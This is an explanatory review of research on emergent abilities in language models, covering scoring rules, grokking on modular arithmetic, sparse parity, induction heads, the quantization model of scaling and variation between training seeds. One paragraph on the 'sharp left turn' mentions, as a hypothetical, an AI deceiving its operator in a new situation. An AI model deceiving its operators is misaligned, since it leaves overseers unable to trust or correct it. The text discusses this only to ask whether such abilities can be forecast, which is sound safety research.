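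The exponent of 0.9 for the loss on sums is about eighteen times the one for average loss. Over the same 29-fold increase in compute, the average loss would fall by about 16 per cent, while the loss on sums fell by 95 per cent. The scoring rule explains why the improvement was invisible at first, but not why these models got better at addition so much faster than at predicting text in general, which nobody could have inferred from the average loss.

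This estimate uses three rounded scores and assumes that all sums are equally hard. If some are harder than others, a given exponent produces a more gradual rise in the score as compute increases, so the exponent for individual sums would have to be higher than 0.9 to produce the same scores.

### Thresholds under continuous measures

Scoring rules do not seem to be the only cause of jumps. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found two cases where jumps remained under measures that change continuously with the model's probabilities. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, and tested them on twelve benchmarks about every 43 billion tokens. They plotted each score against the loss on the training text instead of against size or compute.

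Models of different sizes fell on the same curve. A small model trained long enough to reach a certain loss did about as well as a larger one that reached the same loss sooner. Another 28 models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, gave similar results.

On eight benchmarks, including reading comprehension and general knowledge, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four, they stayed at chance until the loss had fallen to about 2.2, then began to climb. Two of these were collections of multiple-choice exam questions, MMLU in English and C-Eval in Chinese. The other two were a set of school mathematics problems in English and their Chinese translation. The shared threshold is less surprising than it sounds, since the four benchmarks are two kinds of test in two languages.

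Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures, the probability the model gave the right option and the Brier score. The probability stayed flat and then began to rise at the same loss as accuracy. The Brier score improved before that threshold, but Du and colleagues found that this was not real progress on the task.

On a question with four options, a model that has not learned the answer and gives each option a probability of 0.25 has a Brier score of 0.75, where lower is better. If it instead always gives the first option a probability of 1, it is right a quarter of the time and averages 1.5. It can then halve its score by spreading its probability evenly, without learning any answers. Before the threshold, the models in the experiment did no better than the uniform guess. A smooth Brier curve, such as the one for LaMDA, can therefore hide the point at which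 a model starts to learn the answers.

This is the best direct evidence against the view that continuous measures always remove jumps, but it covers only the exam questions. Du and colleagues did not rescore the mathematics problems, where answers take several steps and the argument about exact match is most relevant. The probability of the right option also depends on how plausible the wrong ones seem. Past the threshold the scores rose gradually, so these curves show a sudden change in slope rather than the sudden jump that GPT-3's arithmetic seemed to show.

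The corner is still a problem for forecasters. Someone with results only for models above a loss of 2.2 would have seen no trend to extrapolate, and Du and colleagues measured the threshold only after their models had passed it. A forecaster also can't apply 2.2 to other models, because loss depends on the tokens and the training text.

### Whole answers and useful forecasts

A smooth measure may also fail to capture what people want from a model. Berti and colleagues give the example of 4237 + 5487, which is 9724. If a model answers 2724, only one digit is wrong, so the edit distance is small, but the answer is off by 7,000 and useless for accounting. On a task like this, exact match is a reasonable definition of the capability, and the capability does go from rare to reliable over a limited range of scale. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best measure depends on what people prefer,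 but they knew of no study of whether human judgements of quality have thresholds of this kind.

One can accept this and still want a smooth measure as a warning. A researcher in 2020 would have seen from partial credit that small models were making progress in arithmetic. Predicting when models would get whole sums right is harder. To predict this with the formula above, the researcher would have needed the loss on sums at several model sizes, the length of the answers, and some confidence that the power law would continue. This method is practical, but publishing a smooth curve next to a jagged one after the event doesn't show that anyone could have made the prediction beforehand. Wei called it an open question whether one could take accuracy and loss for a group of small models, predict the loss of a large one, and convert that into its exact-match score.

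The choice of tasks also matters. Wei and colleagues computed the loss for six tasks on which scores had already jumped, but BIG-Bench also had dozens of tasks on which no model did better than chance in 2022. If the loss on those tasks had been falling just as smoothly, forecasters could not have used a falling loss to tell an ability that was about to appear from one that was still far away. A fair test would give forecasters the small models' results on both kinds of task, hide the large models' scores, and ask them to predict which scores will jump and at what scale.

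Some people who study AI risk fear a "sharp left turn", a sudden gain in an AI's abilities that its safety training does not keep up with. The BIG-Bench curves gave some of them hope that the log-probability of dangerous behaviour would rise slowly long before a model acted on it. This could work for behaviour that someone can write down as a test answer, but it is much harder to apply to an ability such as deceiving an operator in a new situation, which has no answer key. A rising log-probability may also mean only that models are getting better at producing coherent text of every kind, much as the right and wrong options in Wei and colleagues' tests became more probable together.

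### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have still not settled the matter, but they now rely less on a few models and look more at what happens during training. In a revised survey covering work up to 2026, Berti and colleagues report conflicting results.

The strongest support for gradual change comes from Sun and Wang (2025), who analysed two sets of models from a public leaderboard, one of 1,186 and the other of 4,569. They found no sharp transition with size on any of twelve benchmarks. The curves were continuous, though some went down as well as up. These samples are much larger than the set of four GPT-3 models, but pooling different families of models can hide jumps. If each family jumps at a different size, as GPT-3 and LaMDA did in arithmetic, the average will rise gradually even though every family has a jump.

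Gu and colleagues (2025) found sharp transitions in the loss itself. They trained models on web text mixed with a small share of invented biographies, then tested whether the models had learned the facts. Below a critical share of biographies, the models memorised almost nothing, even when each fact had appeared thousands of times, but above it they learned the facts. A similar transition occurred as model size increased. The scoring rule cannot have caused these transitions, because the loss falls with every small improvement in the predicted probabilities. However, the data were artificial, and memorising facts may work differently from learning to add.

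Zhao and colleagues (2026) trace some jumps to variation between training runs with different random seeds, which remains under a continuous measure. Elhady and colleagues (2025) describe two models that have the same perplexity but differ greatly on downstream tasks when the test material is unlike the training text. This result limits what Du and colleagues' curves can predict, because their models all trained on the same mixture of text.

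Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) think both sides have relied on the wrong evidence. They argue that emergence in physics means a system has reorganised so that a simpler description, with far fewer variables, is enough to predict its behaviour. Temperature and pressure, for example, describe a gas in this way. No curve of test scores, smooth or jagged, can establish that this has happened inside a network. Establishing it requires finding the mechanism that produces the ability and showing that changing it changes the behaviour. Berti and colleagues adopt this standard and report that researchers have begun to meet it for a few abilities. Most of the 137 abilities that Wei listed as emergent have not yet been tested this way.

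## Modular addition and parity: learning that the score does not show

For two small tasks, modular addition and parity, researchers have worked out what changes inside a network before it suddenly improves. In both, accuracy on new examples stays near chance for most of training and then becomes nearly perfect, although the network has been making steady progress. These jumps occur while a single network trains, whereas GPT-3's jump in arithmetic appeared between models of different sizes.

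### Grokking

Modular arithmetic wraps around like the hours on a clock. Modulo 97, the numbers run from 0 to 96 and then start again, so 90 + 10 is 3. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to fill in tables of such operations. Their best-known example is division modulo 97. The network trained on half of the table and had to predict the other half. It received each number as an arbitrary symbol, and nothing in the symbols themselves indicated that 5 comes after 4.

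The network got nearly all the training examples right in under 1,000 steps. On the unseen half of the table, it did little better than guessing until about step 100,000 and became nearly perfect only after close to a million steps. The loss on that half rose for much of the plateau, which would have been a good reason to stop the run. Power and colleagues called this late improvement grokking.

The delay depends on the amount of training data. On a related task, with 25 to 30 per cent of the table available for training, removing one more per cent of the data lengthened the median delay by 40 to 50 per cent. With plenty of data, the training and validation curves moved more closely together. For a few operations, such as x³ + xy² + y, the network memorised its examples but never generalised within the training budget, even when trained on 95 per cent of the table. A long plateau after memorisation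 therefore does not guarantee a later jump.

### Adding by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer that had learned addition modulo 113. The network trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It memorised these quickly, then generalised to the rest after about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data.

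The network had learned to add by turning a wheel. Imagine a wheel with 113 evenly spaced marks and a pointer at mark 0. To add a and b, the network does the following:

1. It turns the pointer by a marks, and separately by b marks, and stores each angle as a sine and a cosine.
2. It combines the two angles into the angle for a + b, using identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. A full turn brings the pointer back to the start, which takes care of subtracting 113.
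3. For every possible answer c, it turns the pointer back by c marks and takes the cosine of the angle that remains. The cosine is 1 if c is correct and lower otherwise.
4. It repeats this on several wheels, on which each unit moves the pointer by a different number of marks, and adds up the cosines.

The score of an answer c is thus a weighted sum of terms cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), where k is the number of marks per unit. This network used five values of k, its "key frequencies". One wheel would be enough in principle, but the right answer would win only narrowly. Take an answer that is too high by 8:

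| Marks per unit (k) | Cosine for the right answer | Cosine for the answer 8 too high |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 |
| Sum | 5 | 1.395 |

The first wheel can hardly distinguish the two answers, but the sum over all five separates them clearly. (The table weights the wheels equally, which the network did only roughly.)

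Nanda and colleagues checked this account by removing parts of the network's output. Removing any one of the five frequencies raised the loss considerably. Removing everything except the five frequencies lowered the loss by 70 per cent, so the rest of the output had been slightly harmful.

### Memorisation, circuit formation and clean-up

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the finished algorithm, they could look for traces of it earlier in training. They broke down the network's outputs for all pairs of numbers into waves of different frequencies. From these they computed two progress measures, quantities that change steadily before performance changes suddenly.

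Restricted loss is the loss computed after removing everything except a constant and the waves for a + b at the five key frequencies. It measures how well the network would do if it relied on those waves alone. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples after removing only those waves. Memorised answers are spread over many frequencies and survive this removal almost intact, so a high excluded loss means that the network has come to depend on the waves even for examples it once memorised.

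| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | High | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Clean-up | 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

During circuit formation, the network spent 8,000 epochs replacing memorised answers with the general method, while the ordinary training and test losses were both flat. The test loss stayed high because the memorised part still contributed to every output, and its contribution was wrong on new pairs.

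The network switched from memorisation to the wheels because of weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The wheels solve the task with smaller weights than memorisation needs, so once the training loss is close to zero, weight decay favours them and eventually removes the memorised part. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, Varma and colleagues described this in 2023 as a competition between two circuits. They predicted that a network could also lose the general solution after learning it, and their experiments confirmed this.

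How often grokking occurs outside such puzzles depends on the training set-up. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced it on images, text and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic. The paper attributes both results to the size of the weights at the start of training.

### Finding the secret bits

The second task, sparse parity, is a guessing game with strings of random bits. Someone secretly picks a few positions, and the answer for each string is whether the number of 1s in those positions is odd or even. The learner sees strings with their answers and has to find the positions. Suppose that the strings have six bits and the secret positions are 2, 4 and 5:

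| String | Bits at 2, 4 and 5 | Answer | Guess from 2 and 4 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 011010 | 1, 0, 1 | Even | Odd |
| 110100 | 1, 1, 0 | Even | Even |
| 001011 | 0, 0, 1 | Odd | Even |
| 100101 | 0, 1, 0 | Odd | Odd |

A learner who knows two of the three secret positions is still right only half the time, no better than someone who knows none and tosses a coin, because the missing bit has an even chance of reversing the answer. Accuracy therefore doesn't show whether a guess at the positions is close. With 50 bits, there are 19,600 possible sets of three positions, and only one of them gives better accuracy than chance.

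Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained many kinds of network on this task, with fresh random strings at each step so that memorising would not help. In almost all of them, loss and error stayed flat for a long time and then dropped rapidly. The networks do not seem to have been searching at random until they got lucky. A random search is as likely to succeed at the first attempt as at any later one, but in a million runs Barak and colleagues saw no success near the start.

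Their explanation is that the training signal favours the secret positions from the first step. They show this for a single artificial neuron that takes inputs of +1 or −1, adds them up using weights that all start at 1, and outputs the sum if it is positive. Training pushes each weight in the direction that lowers the average loss. For strings of five bits with two secret positions, their formula gives an upward push of 3/16 on each secret bit's weight and a downward push of 1/16 on each of the others. This neuron could never compute the parity, but its weights begin to show which bits matter. The difference shrinks as the strings get longer or the number of secret positions grows, so the network needs many more examples to detect it.

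The slow start followed by a sudden finish comes from the way the weights reinforce one another. Barak and colleagues analysed an idealised network that multiplies several sums together, each containing one secret bit. The weight on a secret bit then grows at a rate equal to the product of the weights on the other secret bits. With three secret bits whose weights all start at 1, the growth rate is the square of the current weight:

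| Share of training time elapsed | Weight on each secret bit |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 99% | 100 |

The weights on the other bits stay at 1, but a long string has so many of these bits that their combined effect outweighs that of the secret bits until very late in training. Barak and colleagues prove that, for long strings, such a network has an error of at least 49 per cent for almost all of its training, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

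In ordinary networks, they tracked progress by the largest change in any single weight since the start of training. This measure rose gradually while loss and accuracy barely moved, and it looked different when they trained a network on pure noise. In two of their network designs, however, the error fell steadily from the beginning, so the plateau is not inevitable.

Changing the scoring rule cannot remove this jump, because the loss itself was flat before it dropped and a one-bit answer leaves no room for partial credit. In *Emergent abilities and grokking*, Barak still groups the parity result with Schaeffer and colleagues' work on arithmetic, because in both cases some other quantity improves gradually. The gradual improvement is easier to find in arithmetic, where anyone with the model's answers can count wrong digits, while progress on parity shows up only in the weights.

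When a network learns sparse parity from fresh strings, the training loss stays high and drops late, which is called abrupt learning. In grokking, the training loss is already low and only the loss on new examples drops late. When Barak and colleagues reused a limited set of strings for the same parity task, the networks first memorised them and then grokked. Large language models see most of their training text only about once, so a late drop in the training loss is the more natural thing to look for in them.

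### Measures that do not need the solution

Restricted and excluded loss are poorly suited to giving warnings, because computing them at epoch 5,000 requires knowing the five frequencies that the network will use at epoch 14,000. Nanda and colleagues read these frequencies off the finished network. They acknowledge that their measures took a lot of manual work, apply to one task, and cannot predict when the jump will come. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers typically derive a progress measure from the completed mechanism and then apply it to earlier checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training.

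The parity measure requires less prior knowledge, since anyone can compute how far the weights have moved without knowing the secret positions. But Barak and colleagues chose it because their analysis of parity suggested it would work there, and it does not carry over to every similar task. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (Lin and Wang, 2026) tried the older measures on networks that had to tell whether two numbers had the same parity, meaning both even or both odd. The movement of the weights levelled off early in training, long before the jump. Restricted loss began to fall only about 50 epochs before the test loss, though one run needed more than 9,000 epochs to generalise.

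Lin and Wang used a method that needs no knowledge of the algorithm. They briefly raised or lowered weight decay, restored it, and recorded how much earlier or later the network generalised. In one run, the size of the change had no consistent effect on the timing early in the plateau. From about epoch 5,000, stronger weight decay reliably made the network generalise earlier and weaker decay delayed it, while test accuracy was still at chance. They found the same pattern in 70 runs on three tasks, all selected for having a clear plateau. This is good evidence that the network changes internally well before test accuracy jumps. However, the method is of little use as an early warning, because measuring the shift in timing requires training until the jump has happened.

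In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) offer measures that one can take at any checkpoint. They divide a network into its last layer, which picks the answer, and the earlier layers, which turn the input into an internal representation. One test trains a new last layer on the current representation and compares its accuracy with the network's own. If the new layer does better, the representation contains useful information that the network is not yet using. Another test measures how well the representation separates inputs with different answers. These tests require knowing the right answers to a set of examples, but not the algorithm that produces them.

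On modular addition, sparse parity and a task with permutations, Chou and colleagues found that the representation improved gradually before the jump, while the last layer had fitted the training examples too closely. Using the same measures, they also found that the "generalisation" in a reported example of grokking on handwritten digits was partly a recovery, because the training set-up had first damaged the representation. These measures improve on restricted loss because they work on several tasks. But researchers already knew that grokking occurs on all three main tasks, and a gradual rise in a measure does not by itself show how high it must go before accuracy changes.

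*Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) describes experiments that searched inside networks for the intermediate results a known algorithm would compute, and found them well before the loss dropped. This method can be used without a finished network, but it requires a good idea of how the task can be solved. Nobody has a list of the intermediate results to look for in an ability such as finding flaws in software.

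### Does grokking occur in language models?

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, report grokking in the pretraining of OLMoE, an open language model with 7 billion parameters that sends each input through a selection of specialised sub-networks, or experts. They studied ten checkpoints, grouped the training text by when the loss on it settled at a low level, and matched each group with similar benchmark questions. Accuracy on the questions rose only after the loss on the matching text had settled, and the delay differed between groups. Meanwhile, the routes that different inputs took through the experts became more alike.

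Li and colleagues propose these routes as a way to monitor generalisation without running any benchmark. The correlations with benchmark accuracy are strong, mostly above 0.92 in absolute value, but they cover only the checkpoints after accuracy had begun its sustained rise, so they cannot show that the routes give advance warning. The rank correlations are also consistent with only four to six checkpoints in each subject. With so few points, almost any two quantities that both change steadily will correlate strongly.

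In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) raise two further objections to the work of Li and colleagues. Li and colleagues gave every checkpoint extra training before testing it, so it is unclear whether the pattern came from pretraining, the original training on text. They also defined grokking by the training loss alone, with no held-out examples for comparison.

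Muckatira and colleagues trained models of 35 to 130 million parameters to get a comparison closer to the original one. They tested whether the models preferred a grammatical sentence to a nearly identical ungrammatical one, and separated sentences whose key phrase had appeared word for word in the training text from those whose key phrase had not. On five kinds of grammatical rule, the models reached 80 per cent accuracy on the familiar phrases before the unfamiliar ones. The lag was larger than randomly dividing the sentences would usually produce.

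This shows that the models handled familiar phrases before they could apply the rule more widely, but it is a weak form of grokking because the experiment lasted only 2,000 steps and had no long plateau like the one in modular division. Phrases that never occur in the training text probably also contain rarer words, which would make them harder for a different reason, and random splits do not control for word rarity.

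The evidence for abrupt learning is more direct. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on a task made up of 16 sparse parities. The total loss fell in steps, with a drop each time the network learned another parity. When they steered the network towards the relevant bits, the plateaus disappeared and it learned the task almost immediately, so most of the delay had come from finding those bits. They also found abrupt changes inside ordinary language models, at times that varied with the random seed.

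## Induction heads and other skills hidden in an average

A language model's loss averages over so many kinds of token that a sudden gain in one skill rarely shows up. The best-known exception is continuing a repeated sequence. This skill improves predictions on so many tokens that learning it leaves a small bump in the loss curve, and in 2022 researchers at the AI company Anthropic linked the bump to a particular change inside the network.

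### Continuing a repeated sequence

Transformers pass information between tokens through components called attention heads. At each token, a head gives a weight to every earlier token and copies information mainly from those with the highest weights. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied a kind of head that completes repetitions. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head makes "sat" more probable. If we treat each word as one token, this takes two heads in different layers:

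1. A head in an earlier layer adds to each token a record of the token before it, so "sat" now carries the record "cat".
2. At the second "cat", a head in a later layer gives the most weight to the token that carries the record "cat". That token is "sat", and the head raises its probability. This second head is the induction head.

The rule works for any pair of tokens, including random pairs that never occurred together in the training text. An ordinary one-layer network cannot apply it, because the second head needs the output of the first.

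Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. They measured how much a model gains from its context by comparing its loss on the 50th token of a passage with its loss on the 500th. In models with more than one layer, the difference grew from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed there. Induction heads formed during the same period, which for large models comes only 1 or 2 per cent of the way through training. The loss curve, which otherwise flattened steadily, became steeper for a while, forming a visible bump.

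The average also hid some predictions that got worse. In the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter novel, the model became much better at completing "Dursleys", a name that had already appeared there. It became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

The evidence that induction heads cause the improvement is strongest for small models. In small attention-only models, removing these heads at test time eliminated almost all the benefit of context. Olsson and colleagues also changed the design so that one head could do what normally takes two. One-layer models then improved as well, and deeper models improved earlier than they had with the original design. For large models, they had only a correlation in time, based on 15 checkpoints.

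In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) found another visible drop in the loss, this time in BERT, a masked language model that learns to fill in blanked-out words from the text on both sides. In three training runs with different random seeds, the loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. At the start of the drop, some attention heads began to link words that belong together grammatically, such as a verb and its object. Soon afterwards, the model got much better at telling grammatical sentences from nearly identical ungrammatical ones. These changes were still abrupt under continuous measures.

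Chen and colleagues then added a penalty for these links to the training loss, and the jump in grammatical ability did not occur. This is good evidence that BERT needs the links to learn grammar. But stronger links don't guarantee better grammar, since the two were not correlated across models trained from different seeds.

### The weight of one skill in the average

Most skills help on far fewer tokens than copying or grammar do. Suppose a model needs some skill for one token in 100,000, and learning it lowers the loss on that token by 2 nats. This multiplies the probability of the correct token by about seven, for example from 12 to 89 per cent, but the average loss falls by only 2/100,000, or 0.00002 nats.

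Kaplan and colleagues found an exponent of 0.05, which means that a model with a loss of 2 nats would improve by the same 0.00002 nats if it had 0.02 per cent more compute. We therefore can't use the loss curve to tell a new skill from a very slightly longer training run. Olsson and colleagues similarly write that the appearance of arithmetic "would be microscopic on the loss curve".

Measuring the average more precisely would not help much, because everything else the model learned in the same interval also changes the average. The gain is obvious when averaging only over the tokens that need the skill, where the loss falls by the full 2 nats, but this requires knowing which tokens those are.

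### The quantization model

If a model learns thousands of skills this way, the small drops could add up to the whole loss curve. Gwern had suggested something similar with his stacked S-curves, and Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, turned the idea into a mathematical theory. They assume that what a model learns consists of separate skills and facts, which they call quanta. A model has either learned a quantum or not, with nothing in between, and it learns the most frequently used ones first. Finally, they assume that the k-th quantum helps on a share of tokens p_k that follows a power law:

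p_k ∝ k^(−(a+1))

In the simplest version, each token depends on one quantum. Its expected loss is E if the model has learned that quantum, and E + g if it has not. After the model has learned n quanta, the average loss is

L_n = E + g · (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + p_(n+3) + …)

For large n, the sum is close to the integral of the power law from n to infinity. The integral of k^(−(a+1)) from n to infinity is n^(−a)/a, so

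L_n − E ∝ n^(−a)

The reducible loss therefore follows a power law, although every single skill is all-or-nothing. With an exponent a of 1, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, the sums are:

| Quanta learned (n) | Reducible loss left | Share of the remaining loss that the n-th quantum removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 61% |
| 10 | 5.8% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 0.60% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.061% | 0.1% |

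The first few quanta produce visible steps in the loss curve, but by the thousandth, each step removes only a thousandth of the remaining loss, so the curve looks smooth. This fits with the induction bump appearing early in training.

To get a scaling law, Michaud and colleagues also need to know how many quanta a model can learn. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to model size, and the loss falls as a power law in model size with the same exponent a. For data, they assume that a model must train on a fixed number of examples of each quantum to learn it. Learning a quantum that is ten times rarer then takes ten times as much data, and the exponent for data is a/(a + 1).

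This would make abilities predictable in principle. Someone who knew how often a skill helps to predict the training text could estimate how much data a model needs to learn it. That frequency is hard to measure for a skill such as finding flaws in software, which is probably many skills combined.

### How well the model fits

Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on data they had built to fit its assumptions. They combined 500 sparse parity puzzles, some much more frequent than others, and trained small networks on the mixture. The networks learned each puzzle suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell along a power law. This shows that many sudden improvements can average into a smooth curve, but not that language has the same structure.

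Michaud and colleagues then measured the loss of Pythia models on each of about 10 million tokens. For the six smaller models, the average loss followed a power law with an exponent of 0.083. On some tokens, the loss dropped at one particular model size, as the theory predicts for a token that depends on one quantum. On most tokens, it fell at several sizes. They suggest that these tokens depend on many quanta, much as many genes influence a person's height.

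This explanation makes the theory hard to refute, because enough small steps can add up to any gradual curve. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation. They also note that the sharp drops on single tokens could be noise, since they had only one training run for each model size.

A more direct test would find the quanta and count how often the model uses them. Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly. They grouped tokens for which training would push the model's parameters in similar directions, assuming that the model used the same internal machinery to predict them. Many groups made sense, such as one in which the model continued numbered sequences. If group size reflects how often the model uses a quantum, an exponent of 0.083 implies that size should fall with rank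 with a slope of −1.08. They measured −1.24, with an uncertainty of 0.2 or more. This agrees with the theory, but the test is weak because an uncertainty that large allows values of a from about 0.04 to 0.44.

The theory's assumption that quanta are independent also looks doubtful, because BERT's grammatical ability depended on its attention links. When Chen and colleagues suppressed these links, another strategy appeared earlier, so skills can also compete. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory predicts the exponent for parameters well but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps.

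A power law in the loss is also weak evidence for this mechanism. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) derives a power law by assuming that the barriers to learning skills are exponentially distributed, rather than that skill frequencies follow a power law. Wang (2026), in *Coupled Scaling*, shows mathematically that if a network can skip valuable skills and learn later ones first, the same set of skills can produce a range of exponents.

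### Breakthroughs inside a smooth curve

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, look for sudden learning without deciding in advance which skills to test. Their method, POLCA, tracks the loss on each token separately and divides the change in that loss according to the direction in which the network's weights moved. Dividing by direction is useful because predicting a token may require several skills, which the network may learn at different times.

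The method first finds directions in which the loss surface curves most sharply at various points in training. It then estimates how much of the change in each token's loss came from movement along each direction. Finally, it groups tokens whose losses changed at similar times along the same direction.

Kangaslahti and colleagues tried this on a network with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping the digits of the answers by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions fairly well, but not the digits that needed a carry. In the purest group for carrying, 51 per cent of the digits needed a carry, compared with 97 per cent when the groups were made with POLCA. After step 1,000, when the average loss had levelled off, 35.5 per cent of POLCA's groups still showed a breakthrough, but none of the groups based on ordinary loss did.

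Comparing the purest groups favours POLCA somewhat, because it re-sorts the digits for every direction and so has more groups to choose from. But one of the first two directions already gave a group that was 90 per cent carries, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance.

They also applied the method to a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one group with a simple grammatical description. One group, for example, consisted of "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Along another direction, the loss fell for one kind of noun phrase while rising for a similar kind.

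These breakthroughs are sudden changes in one component of a token's loss. The total loss on the same tokens often stayed smooth, because movement in other directions partly offset or blurred the change. POLCA therefore gives some support to the idea that smooth learning consists of discrete events, but a hidden breakthrough doesn't always mean that the model suddenly gained an ability. The method needs frequent checkpoints (every 20 steps in the addition experiment) and a lot of computation, which would make it hard to use on large models.

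### The same model trained again

A random seed determines a model's initial weights and, usually, the order in which it sees the training text. Researchers usually train each model size with one seed. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small transformers to see how much the seed matters.

In one experiment, they trained 200 networks of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the scores were bimodal, meaning that they formed two clusters, one low and one high. As the networks grew, the share in the high cluster mostly rose gradually. But the most common score jumped as soon as the high cluster became the larger one. An invented example, in which failed runs score 5 per cent and successful ones 90 per cent, shows how this happens:

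| Chance that a run succeeds | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 5% |
| 40% | 39% | 5% |
| 60% | 56% | 90% |
| 80% | 73% | 90% |

Someone who trained one network per size would probably see a jump somewhere in this table, but its position would depend on luck. Zhao and colleagues found that some seeds gave a sudden jump and others gave a nearly straight line, with the same task and training data.

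Some of the change was sudden. No network with fewer than three layers learned to add the longer numbers, but at three layers a cluster of high-scoring runs appeared. The skill seems to require a minimum network size, though most runs succeeded only at larger sizes.

The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst-predicted token of each answer, so the scoring rule alone had not caused them. An average over many seeds can still rise smoothly, but a developer releases a single model, whose performance may not follow that average.

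Zhao and colleagues could not afford to train large language models from scratch many times, so they took Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, reset the weights of the final attention layer and the output layer to random values, and trained the models further on news text mixed with MMLU exam questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. When 10 per cent of the text was MMLU, the 500-million-parameter models split into two clusters. One scored near zero because its models did not answer in the required format. The other scored at or above 25 per cent, which is what guessing gives. All the 1.5-billion-parameter models scored around or above that level.

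The split therefore mostly reflects whether a run learned to answer multiple-choice questions at all, which is a much smaller skill than knowing the answers. But the loss on MMLU was also bimodal, while the training loss formed a single smooth cluster, so two runs with almost the same training loss could differ in whether they had the skill.

A larger model can even do worse than a smaller one. Zhao and colleagues trained networks to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted both the correct rule of English grammar and a simpler rule based on word order. They tested the networks on sentences where the two rules gave different answers. Three-layer networks scored around 70 per cent and applied neither rule consistently. Most six-layer networks scored 100 per cent, but some scored zero because they always applied the word-order rule.

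### Copying attention patterns into an earlier checkpoint

Baherwani and colleagues looked for the cause of this variation in ordinary language models, using Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size. One task was to continue a repeated run of digits: after "1" to "9" and then "1" to "8", the model had to predict "9". All the models with 160 or 410 million parameters learned this, but some of the smaller ones never did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average. Within a single run, the probability of the correct digit stayed very low and then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints, usually 1,000 steps apart.

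They then tested whether the model had lacked the right attention patterns, the weights that heads give to earlier tokens. They gave the same prompt to the checkpoints just before and just after the jump. In the earlier checkpoint, they replaced one head's attention pattern at a time with the pattern from the later one, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. Replacing the patterns of the 16 most helpful heads together, and changing nothing else, recovered most of the later checkpoint's performance. Two of these heads acted as the induction pair, one attending to the previous token and the other copying.

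The experiment worked similarly on three other tasks, including one where the model must work out which of two people receives something. The results show that the rest of the network could already use the right information once the heads supplied it. It is less clear why the heads learned their patterns when they did. Baherwani and colleagues picked the 16 heads by their effect on the same prompt, which makes the recovery look somewhat better than it would in an independent test.

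Experiments with artificial data suggest that the patterns are hard to find because there are so many places to look. Baherwani and colleagues trained networks to predict rows of coloured cells, where the colour of each cell depended on three neighbouring cells in the previous row. With 512 cells in a row, the networks made no progress in 10,000 steps. Steering their attention towards the right cells removed almost all the delay, as it had with the sparse parities. More attention heads also helped, perhaps because each head searches separately. This could be one reason larger models acquire skills earlier.

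### Training the largest model once

A laboratory usually trains its largest model only once because each run is so expensive. If skills depend partly on luck, a single run can give a good estimate of how much a model of that size learns but a poor estimate of which skills it learns. Suppose 100 skills of equal weight are near the threshold, and each has an independent 50 per cent chance of appearing. The model will almost always learn between 40 and 60 of them, so the average loss will vary little from run to run even though the set of skills will be different each time.

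A model's failure on a test for a dangerous skill is therefore weak evidence about the next model. Another model of the same size could still acquire the skill, even with the same training data. In the lay summary of *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Zhao and colleagues advise against judging what models of a given size can do from a single model.

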